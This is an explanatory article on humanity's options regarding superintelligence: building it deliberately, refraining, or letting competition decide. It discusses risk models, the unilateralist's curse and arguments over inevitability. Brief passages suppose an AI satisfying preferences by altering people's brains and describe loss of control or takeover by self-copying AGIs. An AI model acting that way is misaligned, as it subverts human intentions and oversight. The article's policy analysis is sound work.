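# Building superintelligence, refraining from it, or letting it emerge unplanned

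## What superintelligence is and what the three options are

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds both the best humans and large human organisations at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, but several large companies are working towards one. Humanity could build superintelligence on purpose, refrain from building it for a time or for good, or make no common decision and let competition among developers determine whether it gets built. Researchers, officials and company heads disagree about which course is best, and some doubt that humanity has a choice.

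### The basic terms

The definition doesn't specify how large a margin counts as "far." *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a thought experiment. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them on virtually any subject, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with later tools they might spend the ten years building a superintelligence and have it do the work. The requirement to excel at virtually any subject rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold, programs that outperform people only at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, respectively.

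*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses a less demanding definition. It requires AI to be "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and does not mention organisations. An AI could meet this definition by outperforming every individual chemist and still accomplish less than the chemistry profession as a whole.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. Genewein and colleagues place it at the level of the median person. One such system could keep a shop's accounts, draft its lease and learn its stockroom software, each about as well as an ordinary employee. In practice, the first AGI's abilities would be uneven, because present models already surpass people at many tasks.

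Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people at large, intend. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, illustrate the difficulty with a machine whose goal is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It might follow its instructions literally by altering people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call alignment a local solution because aligning one system does not align those built in other laboratories. Alignment therefore affects how each of humanity's options would turn out, but it is not itself another option.

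Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape the world. In a conversation with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of chimpanzees, which are clever but whose fate depends on humans. People could lose control in a sudden takeover or through a long series of handovers to machines, each of which saves somebody time or money. This could happen before superintelligence exists. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that AGIs able to copy themselves easily and coordinate better than humans might gain more power than humans without being much more intelligent.

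An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI works out how to build a smarter AI, which then builds a smarter one still. It could carry AI from the human level to far beyond it in a short time. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if one AI could do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, 10,000 copies of it would, on paper, do the work of a million researchers. Even if bottlenecks cancelled out nearly all of that gain and research overall went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

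Whether such a process runs away depends on how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If capability $x$ grows at a rate proportional to itself, $dx/dt = kx$, growth is exponential with a fixed doubling time. If better AI also raises the proportional growth rate, as in $dx/dt = kx^2$, then $x(t) = x_0/(1 - kx_0t)$, which reaches infinity at the finite date $t = 1/(kx_0)$. Real systems do not reach infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before that date. They say nobody yet knows where in AI research the frictions will set in.

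### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is no longer limited to narrow feats. Genewein and colleagues list cases in which AI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. They still judge current models not general enough to count as AGI. Effective computing power is growing roughly tenfold a year, the combined effect of better chips (1.5 times a year), more spending on them (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times).

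*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that explicitly aim to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, adds Meta, Alibaba and firms devoted mainly or solely to superintelligence, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc. Its evidence is weaker for Alibaba, because the headline it cites refers to AGI rather than superintelligence.

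### Three options and two questions

Building on purpose means that a body able to bind everyone who could build superintelligence decides to create it and sets the terms: who builds it, when, what evidence of safety must come first, and who controls the result. Refraining means that such a body decides against building it. This may be a pause, which is meant to end; a conditional prohibition, which lasts until developers meet stated conditions such as proof of safety; or relinquishment, which is permanent. Unplanned emergence means that superintelligence results from many separate decisions, none of which was to create it on agreed terms.

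Public argument often confuses whether superintelligence will exist with whether anyone will decide that it should. Superintelligence could come into existence with or without such a decision, so "for or against superintelligence" is a poor summary of the choice. The three options also leave out the case in which nobody decides anything and superintelligence does not appear, because the technology proves too hard or the money runs out. This differs from refraining because it would be the result of luck, good or bad, rather than policy.

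Superintelligence can emerge unplanned even when every company building it has a plan, just as a traffic jam can form from journeys that drivers planned individually. Hendrycks and colleagues count several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way, and each has a budget and a goal. But no company's plan covers how many rivals run alongside it, how much testing time remains when a competitor is close, or what happens when several such systems meet. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar point from the economist James Miller: each developer may reason that if it does not take a given risk, somebody else will, so the more developers there are, the more risk they all take.

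There may never be a moment when the question of whether to build superintelligence comes up for decision. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, allows that superintelligence might have no launch date and could instead come through a continuous, distributed process of small advances and deployments. The label "unplanned" describes the outcome for the world. Executives still choose to build and are responsible for that choice, which answers the objection that the label lets them off lightly.

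A single state's crash programme is hard to classify. The state decides deliberately, but it also decides for everyone else without their agreement. If a second state does the same, the result is competition again, between larger competitors.

### How others have divided the field

Four published classifications overlap with these options but do not match them, partly because they classify different things. Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for society and grouped them into doing nothing, integrating AGI into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities and relinquishing the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise three strategies open to states (hands-off, moratorium and monopoly) and add their own. Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios for how governments might respond. Amadori and colleagues sort beliefs about what AI will do into dominance, extinction and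 replacement.

Unplanned emergence appears as "do nothing", as the hands-off strategy and as Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch scenario, in which private firms develop AI with little government intervention. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that ignoring the risk requires confidence in at least one of four propositions:

- AGI is very remote.
- AGI poses no major risk.
- Very little effective work on the problem is possible yet.
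- The destruction of humanity would not matter.

They rejected all four. They argued against the first only on the grounds that expert forecasts were too unreliable to support confidence either way. The results of 2026 are much stronger evidence against it. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a hands-off strategy, whose supporters say that rules would let China win, that controls on chip exports would concentrate power, and that open release of models is safe because AI favours defenders. A government that accepts these arguments has chosen a policy, but it has not decided to create superintelligence on any terms. The intellectual support for this stance comes from the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over existing jobs without upsetting the basic order of states and economies. On that view, no common decision seems necessary.

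Refraining covers more than relinquishment, the last of Sotala and Yampolskiy's categories. They dismissed relinquishment as unviable, arguing that no society has ever permanently given up a comparably general technology. Yet they supported regulation, and one regulatory proposal they reviewed is a treaty under which states would temporarily prohibit research that worried an expert body. In their scheme, a pause therefore counts as regulation and a permanent ban as relinquishment. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a voluntary moratorium with no means of verification. Barnett and Scher propose a worldwide Halt, possibly decades long, that would end when the field has justified confidence in its safety. It would rely on an "Off Switch", the means of stopping AI development on demand. They expect cautious development after the Halt, so in their plan refraining is a stage on the way to building.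 The usual motive for refraining is the extinction doctrine, which holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence.

Deliberate building gets surprisingly little attention in these four works. Sotala and Yampolskiy give it no heading among their societal proposals, and the rest of their survey mostly assumes that somebody will build AGI and considers how to make it safe. The monopoly strategy and the US National Project scenario both centre on one state racing for supremacy. A state might try this because of the dominance doctrine, which predicts that the first to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power and keep the system under control. A joint decision to build comes up only in passing, as an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The four works therefore offer little basis for comparing building on agreed terms with the other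 options.

Threats of sabotage between rival states do not fit neatly into any of the three options, because they would produce restraint without a common decision to refrain. Hendrycks and colleagues favour such threats, while Barnett and Scher treat them as a separate scenario.

People do not fit neatly into the doctrines either, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. They place essays by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under replacement, and also list him among those who give a probability of AI catastrophe, which he puts at 10–25%. Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree about how powerful superintelligence would be, but disagree about whether anyone will learn to control it in time.

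Only Barnett and Scher grade their categories by risk. In their table, "lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
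| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The grades are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, with no survey or model behind them. Both advocate a halt and work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They say the grades follow mainly from the general description of each scenario, so the "Low" marks for a Halt apply to a halt that holds. They grade both middle rows, the national project and Light-Touch, "High" for loss of control. They think a national project would keep dangerous models out of many hands, so they grade it "Low" for misuse, but they do not think central direction by one state would make the AI itself any easier to control than under Light-Touch.

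### Transition risk and state risk

Comparing building with waiting requires distinguishing two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates as long as the world stays in its present condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Transition risk, or step risk, is the one-off danger of moving to a new condition, and it does not in general depend on how long the move takes. Bostrom illustrates the two with a patient who has severe heart disease and faces a small risk that accumulates each day without surgery, or a large risk during the few hours of the operation.

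With a constant yearly hazard $h$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. If superintelligence arrives at the end of that time and carries a transition risk $p(t)$, the chance of coming through both is

$$e^{-ht}\,(1 - p(t)).$$

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose ten years of safety research would cut the transition risk from 20% to 15%. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting those ten years raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 84%. If the hazard is 2.5% a year, waiting lowers it to about 66%.

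Much therefore depends on what counts as state risk. For the species, $h$ includes only dangers such as asteroids or engineered plagues. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that Bostrom at the time thought these risks were low compared with the step risk from AI, which is a reason for patience. For people now alive, $h$ also includes ordinary death. Bostrom now stresses that 170,000 people die every day, and puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which corresponds to a hazard of about 2.5% a year.

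Both calculations assume that superintelligence arrives on a single date. Bostrom expects the same reasoning to apply to a gradual process, and it may. But if superintelligence emerges piecemeal, each new deployment could add a little transition risk, and the total would keep growing as long as deployments continued, much as a state risk does.

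## Whether the decision can be avoided

Comparing transition risk with state risk helps only people who can act on the result. No existing body can decide on humanity's behalf whether to build superintelligence, so it may seem possible to leave the question open. People who want a decision often reply that leaving it open is itself a decision. Whether this is true depends on who would be deciding and what can happen in the meantime.

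### The argument that inaction selects an outcome

Written out as numbered premises, the reply runs as follows:

1. By any given date, either somebody will have built superintelligence or nobody will have.
2. What people do now changes the odds of each outcome, and the terms on which superintelligence would arrive.
3. If those who could intervene do nothing, the default trajectory continues, with whatever odds it carries.
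4. So those who could intervene and do nothing have selected the odds of the default trajectory.

The first premise would also be true of perpetual-motion machines, so the argument rests on the other two. Technological determinists reject the second because they think superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, but the history of other technologies gives it some support. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from several cases that social attitudes towards a technology and its regulation strongly influence whether anyone pursues it. For example, the head of a power company would risk their reputation just by suggesting nuclear plants that ignored safety standards.

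The third premise is close to a definition, but "do nothing" describes only the people who aren't developing AI, because on the default trajectory companies hire researchers, buy chips and train models.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is limited in two ways. A person who decides by inaction chooses only the odds of each outcome, so the result may still surprise everyone. Inaction also counts as a decision only if the person knows of an alternative and can make it more likely. A farmer who has never heard of superintelligence leaves the default in place just as a president does, but the farmer has not made a decision.

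### Forced options

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James distinguished choices that can be avoided from those that cannot. He was defending the right to hold religious beliefs without conclusive evidence, but his distinction also applies to actions. James calls a choice between two hypotheses an option. An option is avoidable if there is a third course. For example, somebody told to go out with or without an umbrella can stay at home. An option is forced if the two alternatives cover every possibility, as in "Either accept this truth or go without it". A man who hesitates forever to propose to a woman, because he is not sure she will be a perfect wife, loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

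Whether the choice about superintelligence is forced therefore depends on its wording. "Build it on agreed terms or prohibit it" is avoidable, because the world can do neither and let competition continue. "Prohibit it now or don't" is forced, but so is any choice of the form "do X now or don't do X now", as Princeton University's guide to *The Will to Believe* points out. Everyone faces countless such choices at every moment, such as whether to take up the oboe this afternoon, and rightly ignores nearly all of them.

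James therefore also distinguished momentous options from trivial ones. An option is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stake is large and the choice is hard to reverse. His example was an invitation to join the explorer Nansen's expedition to the North Pole, which would probably never be repeated. An option is trivial if a mistake does little harm or the chooser can undo it, as when a chemist spends a year on a hypothesis and then drops it. So the argument from inaction is persuasive only when waiting means losing an important opportunity.

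Two decisions about the same AI model show the difference. A company is deciding whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned and allow anyone to run a copy, while a government is deciding whether to ban such publication. The company can wait a month and still choose either to publish the weights or to keep them private. But if the government waits that long, the company may publish first, and no later ban will recall the copies. Both face a forced option every day, but only the government risks losing one of its alternatives, because somebody else can act while it waits.

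A world without superintelligence can usually still build it later, so waiting keeps that option open. But if developers carry on in the meantime, waiting can close the option of refraining, because a world that has lost control of a superintelligence cannot go back. People who die during the wait also lose the chance to benefit from superintelligence.

### Who faces the choice

An individual researcher cannot avoid choosing whether to work on the technology. One resignation seldom changes much, because the employer can hire somebody else. A company can cancel its own training runs but not those of its rivals. A state can bind every company on its territory, so its inaction matters far more. But the same problem arises between states. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if everyone defers to national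 laws, the state with the most favourable view of a project is the one most likely to allow it.

It is harder to say whether humanity as a whole faces this decision, because it may not be an agent. It has no procedure for forming an intention and no means of carrying one out. James described a train where a few robbers loot all the passengers, even though each passenger is brave enough to resist. The robbers can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else stands up. Each passenger faces a forced option, to resist or sit still, but the group doesn't, because it has no way of choosing. The robbery is therefore not the result of a group decision.

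James thought the passengers would all rise if each believed that the others would. In this way, separate individuals can become a group that makes decisions. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a case in which people who could each have gone ahead alone created a procedure for deciding together. The precedent is encouraging but small, since the participants shared a profession and the halt lasted less than a year.

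### One builder is enough

If one developer succeeds, superintelligence will exist even if everyone else has held back. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, classified strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some larger body, such as a legislature or the world's states. A unanimous strategy fails if a single party defects. He argued that speeding up a technology takes a local strategy, while slowing one down takes a majoritarian one. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, in his view, but much easier than changing global politics. Halting or relinquishing a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible.

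Yudkowsky added that a majoritarian strategy works only if no lone defector can cause a global catastrophe, a condition that still divides people who want restraint. Most people obey the law against arson, and cities survive the few who don't. If one unsafe superintelligence could defeat everything else, good conduct by 95% of developers would not be enough. Yudkowsky regarded whether it could as a fact about the technology that no one gets to choose.

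He has since come to favour the halt he once thought impossible. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online material for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for governments to make sure that nobody uses AI chips to develop more capable AI. If building superintelligence takes large numbers of specialised chips, a halt requires the consent of the governments that can control those chips, not of every programmer on Earth. That makes it less like a unanimous strategy and more like a majoritarian one with enforcement. Chips may become less of a constraint, though. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, and many more groups could afford it.

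Refraining from building superintelligence requires nearly everyone's cooperation. So does building it on agreed terms, because the agreement has to bind those who would prefer other terms or an earlier date. Without an agreement, a few actors can build it on their own. Both deliberate options are therefore harder to bring about than unplanned emergence, whatever their merits.

### The unilateralist's curse

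Some of this difficulty would remain even if every developer wanted only what was best for the world. Suppose ten actors could each build superintelligence, and each has an independent 10% chance of going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one builds is about 65%. In general, with $N$ actors and a probability $p$ for each,

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

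To bring the joint risk back down to 10%, each of the ten would have to be only about 1% likely to proceed.

Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting bias towards action the unilateralist's curse, and derive it from honest mistakes. In their model, each agent wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone. None knows the action's true value $V^*$, so each relies on an estimate with a random error, which is as likely to make it too low as too high. But the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, as Armstrong notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016).

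Suppose the action is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the agents' estimation error. A lone agent misjudges it as beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. The chance rises even though no agent in the model is greedy or reckless, and no agent's judgement gets worse as the group grows.

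The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in a similar position in 1939. He noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which meant a chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his disclosure did harm on balance. Refraining once from building superintelligence is likewise not enough, since circumstances change and people reconsider. If ten actors each have an independent 1% chance of going ahead in any given year, the chance that at least one does so within a decade is 63%.

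These figures assume that the actors make their judgements independently. If all ten read the same evidence and always reached the same verdict, the chance in the original example would be 10% rather than 65%. AI developers hire from the same pool and read the same papers, so their errors surely overlap. They are also motivated by money and rivalry, not only altruism. These motives make each developer more likely to proceed, so there is still a danger that at least one will, but honest misjudgement may not be the cause.

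The curse also works in reverse. When an initiative needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party can block it, as when a treaty cannot take effect until every signatory ratifies it. If ten states are each independently 90% likely to ratify, the treaty has only a 35% chance of taking effect. This could defeat a treaty to halt AI development or one to build superintelligence together.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such situations should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They could pool their information first, or act only if the expected benefit exceeds a higher threshold. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from 0.54 standard deviations with two agents to 1 with four. They could also vote on the project. If each of ten actors independently has a 10% chance of favouring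 it, the chance that six or more do is about one in 7,000.

A vote requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues observe that an electorate of those able to carry out a project leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they judged the project a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this flaw, since it would exclude everyone who stayed out of the business because it seemed too dangerous. It would also exclude the billions of people whom the result would affect.

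Some critics deny that acting alone needs a remedy. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) gives the Scandinavian freedom to roam, which lets anyone walk across another person's land without asking, as an example of a good unilateral right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that conformity and fear of punishment already discourage people more than enough from acting alone, and lists people such as Harriet Tubman whose defiance did great good. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Their principle might have required Daniel Ellsberg to keep the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to himself.

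The concession applies only weakly to superintelligence. The right to roam comes with a duty not to disturb the natural environment, and the LessWrong writer accepts that weapons technology calls for special caution. A developer of superintelligence would impose a possibly irreversible risk on everyone. Investors also reward developers for going ahead, so the usual pressures against acting alone are weak.

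### Acts and omissions

Many people, including many moral philosophers, hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. For example, pushing a stranger into a river is worse than failing to throw a rope to one who is drowning. On this view, a government that lets companies build superintelligence has not built it itself, and calling its inaction a decision blurs a moral difference.

The distinction affects how much blame someone deserves, but the argument from inaction is about what will happen, and the stranger drowns either way. Even people who give the distinction great weight usually accept a duty to throw the rope when doing so takes little effort or risk, and a stronger duty for lifeguards. Governments are more like lifeguards than passers-by, because protecting the public is part of their job. Companies cannot appeal to the distinction at all, since training a model is an act.

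The distinction between causing harm and allowing it also favours refraining over building. Bostrom answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by saying that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it. This compares deaths from old age, which people who refrained would allow, with deaths from AI, which builders would cause. Readers who think causing death is much worse than allowing it will not accept the comparison as it stands, while those who think the two are equally bad have to give full weight to the deaths that delay would allow. Someone who ignores the distinction when blaming governments for inaction cannot consistently rely on it to dismiss the deaths that a halt would allow.

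### Whether one actor's choice makes a difference

A developer may say that abstaining would achieve nothing because others will build superintelligence anyway. The strength of this excuse depends partly on how many rivals there are and how determined they are, and it increases with both. An actor's withdrawal changes whether superintelligence appears only if that actor would have gone ahead and nobody else would. If $N$ actors each independently go ahead with probability $p$, the probability of this is $p(1-p)^{N-1}$. With ten actors at 10% each, one withdrawal lowers the overall chance of superintelligence from 65% to 61%, which is a large reduction when the whole world is at stake. If each actor is instead 50% likely to proceed, one withdrawal lowers the chance only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

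It is never complete, however. Abstaining may delay the result, and a year's delay can matter if people use it to test safety. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* grants that somebody else would have invented the machine gun slightly later, but argues that this reasoning fails for an invention that could end human history. Abstaining may also change what others do. Each of James's passengers is right that standing up alone would be futile, but one who stands up may prompt others to join. Abstaining may equally persuade rivals that they now face less competition, in which case it makes things worse.

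The excuse is much weaker for states than for companies, because a government that hosts several leading developers can change $p$ for all of them at once.

### Whether the question is premature

If superintelligence is centuries away or impossible, nobody needs to decide about it now. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected several versions of this view. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann held that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures. David Deutsch, a physicist, argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers could at most speed up the testing of theories. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that can be improved indefinitely. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, thought the distributed intelligence of society would always outmatch a single computer.

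None of these arguments rules out superintelligence as defined here. McDermott may be right about indefinite improvement, but superintelligence only needs to surpass large organisations, and it could then stop improving. If Deutsch is right that machines can add only speed, that may be enough, because a machine that did a century of a research institute's work in one year would far exceed the institute. Heylighen's comparison is with a single machine, but developers can run many thousands of copies of a system that work together.

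Even in 2014, when it was easier to believe that superintelligence was remote, that belief was a weaker reason for inaction than its supporters hoped. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that people think asteroid impacts are worth studying, although even a high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact per hundred thousand years gives only about a 0.1% chance of one in the next century. They judged AGI within a century to be considerably more likely than that.

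Timing also depends on how long preparations take. If states would need ten years to negotiate and verify an agreement, and superintelligence is eight years away, they should have started two years ago. But a strict halt on a technology that was never going to work could needlessly deprive people of useful medicines and tools. This is a reason to begin with measures that are easy to reverse.

### The value of deferring

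A better reason for waiting is that people will know more later. James agreed that scientists should usually suspend judgement, since nature's facts stay the same while they gather evidence. A judge, however, often has to rule on whatever evidence is available. The decision about superintelligence is more like the judge's, because the situation changes while people study it.

An example with invented figures shows the possible value of waiting. Suppose a safe superintelligence has a value of 1, an unsafe one −3, and none at all 0, and there is a 70% chance that it would be safe. Building at once then has an expected value of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.2$, which is worse than never building. Now suppose ten years of research would reveal for certain whether it is safe. Waiting, and building only if the research shows it is safe, has an expected value of 0.7. But if there is a 50%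 chance that somebody builds during those ten years anyway, the expected value falls to $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) = 0.25$.

Most of the benefit therefore comes from delaying construction rather than the decision. Delaying construction for ten years requires someone to impose a pause and enforce it. A government that only delays the decision also gets the new knowledge, but perhaps too late to use it.

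Real research will not deliver certainty, and waiting has drawbacks that the example leaves out. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast and a long wait gains little if it is extremely slow. The legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, suggested putting off dedicated countermeasures while gathering information. That is sensible as long as nobody is likely to build superintelligence in the meantime, which was easier to believe when he wrote.

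### What can and cannot be avoided

Humanity can avoid making a common decision, as it did when it took up agriculture. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argues that competitive pressures will determine the future unless there is a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or defences so strong that communities can ignore their competitors. Assadi counts a compromise among the dominant powers as a choice even if it fully satisfies none of them. No such compromise exists for superintelligence. If that continues, superintelligence will arrive or fail to arrive without humanity having decided which.

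People and institutions that understand the alternatives and can shift the odds cannot avoid the decision. A government that knows it could restrict development is choosing not to for as long as it waits. It may have good reasons to wait, but it is responsible for waiting, just as a company is responsible for building. Responsibility grows with the power to change the result, so an ordinary voter has only a little. Before that decision, governments must also choose whether to create the treaties and inspections that would make a common decision possible. They can do this without settling whether superintelligence should exist, and if they wait until somebody is about to build it, there may not be enough time.

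## Whether superintelligence is inevitable

A government is responsible for waiting only if it could have done something else. If superintelligence is bound to come whatever anyone does, refraining is not an option, and only the timing and manner of its arrival remain open. People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean any of three things:

- It will come eventually, unless research stops.
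- It will come soon.
- Nobody can stop it.

Refraining from building superintelligence is impossible only if nobody can stop its development. Someone who thinks superintelligence will come eventually can still favour a ban that lasts two centuries. Someone who expects it within five years is forecasting where the present course leads, and that course can change, just as a company forecast to go bankrupt can still cut its costs. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people in the AI safety field tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, and to conclude that a halt would achieve nothing if it cannot last forever.

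### The technological completion conjecture

The technological completion conjecture, as Bostrom (2009) called it in *The Future of Humanity*, supports the claim that superintelligence will come eventually. It holds that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease".

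The reasoning is that general progress makes hard things easy. If nobody funds a capability, people may still reach it by an indirect route, or better instruments and theories may one day make the direct route take very little effort. Funding decisions therefore change when and in what order capabilities arrive, but not which ones humanity ends up with.

EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a broader version that covers every capability the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's narrower wording is easier to defend because it leaves out devices that nobody will bother to make. Superintelligence fits the narrower wording too, since the ability to outthink large organisations is surely an important basic capability.

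Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that people never reach it, however long they try. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence that held while other science continued would be an example of the second. Citing the conjecture to show that no such ban could hold is therefore circular, because the conjecture is true only if no such ban ever holds.

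The conjecture also leaves open whether research will continue. Bostrom points out that someone could accept it and still expect development to stop before all the capabilities it covers are achieved. An argument that nobody can stop superintelligence would also need to show that nobody can end the relevant research, and the conjecture doesn't support that claim.

The conjecture does, however, give supporters of a ban reason for concern, because its condition covers science and technology as a whole. If governments outlawed AI research while chip design, neuroscience and mathematics carried on, the condition would still be met, and if the conjecture is true, the ban would only delay superintelligence.

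How much comfort there is in delay depends on how the risk of a breach changes over time. Let $p_t$ be the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in decade $t$, given that nobody has done so before. The chance that it ever happens is

$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t).$$

Let $p_t$ be the chance that someone builds superintelligence in decade $t$, given that nobody has before. If $p_t$ stays at 10%, the chance that someone has built it reaches 99.5% after 500 years. But if governments get better at enforcement and $p_t$ halves every decade, the chance that anybody ever builds it is only about 19%. A small chance each decade makes superintelligence certain in the long run only if that chance doesn't shrink too fast. Cheaper computing would raise $p_t$.

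Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it. A state can keep a bomb in a silo for decades, for example. This is less reassuring about superintelligence, because developers have to run an AI system to train and test it, so they will have used it to some extent by the time they know what they have built.

### Whether it will come soon

Bostrom gives no dates for his conjecture. Predictions that superintelligence is near usually extend a trend, and people were extending such trends long before there were computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later predicted that technological progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) includes Adams among the forerunners in its history of the belief that AI will transform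 society. It credits Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, with the first published claim, in 1983, that a technological "singularity" is inevitable. Vinge was more confident that it would happen than about how, and he thought the technical details were unimportant.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered the objection that growth in any one technology levels off by arguing that a new technology then takes over, so that a series of S-shaped curves, each steeper than the last, adds up to steady exponential growth. He dated the singularity to the mid-2040s. His argument depends largely on whether a new technology always takes over, which cannot be established from past curves. Fisher and Severini use the term "strong transformationalists" for people who think the transformation is certain. "Weak" transformationalists think it is likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence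 proves feasible, and Fisher and Severini count Bostrom among them.

Genewein and colleagues list results that are direct evidence that AI is already doing expert work. These results make an early arrival of superintelligence much more plausible than it was when Vinge wrote, and the case for it no longer depends on arguments about coal or the history of the universe. But the trend behind the results partly reflects what people have chosen to pay for. If investors merely stopped raising their spending, effective computing power would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of tenfold. That superintelligence will arrive soon is a good forecast of what happens by default, but it does not show that this course is fixed.

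### The selection argument

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and society has to adapt. Stated so baldly it is easy to refute, since people plainly do choose what to fund. A more careful version relies on competition, and sometimes goes by the name of military–economic adaptationism. It has four steps:

1. A new technology gives those who adopt it an economic or military advantage.
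2. States compete for security, and firms compete for customers and capital.
3. Those that decline the technology fall behind, until rivals conquer them, drive them out of business or frighten them into adopting it.
4. In the long run, nearly every surviving state and firm therefore uses the technology, whether or not anyone wanted that result.

The argument resembles natural selection. It leaves every individual free to refuse, and predicts only that refusers will not last.

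How quickly refusers disappear depends on the size of the adopters' advantage. If adopters start with 1% of the world economy and their annual growth rate exceeds everyone else's by $s$, they reach half of it after $\ln(99)/s$ years. That is 230 years if $s$ is two percentage points and 23 years if it is twenty. Refusers therefore have several generations to change the rules if the advantage is modest, but may have no time if it is overwhelming.

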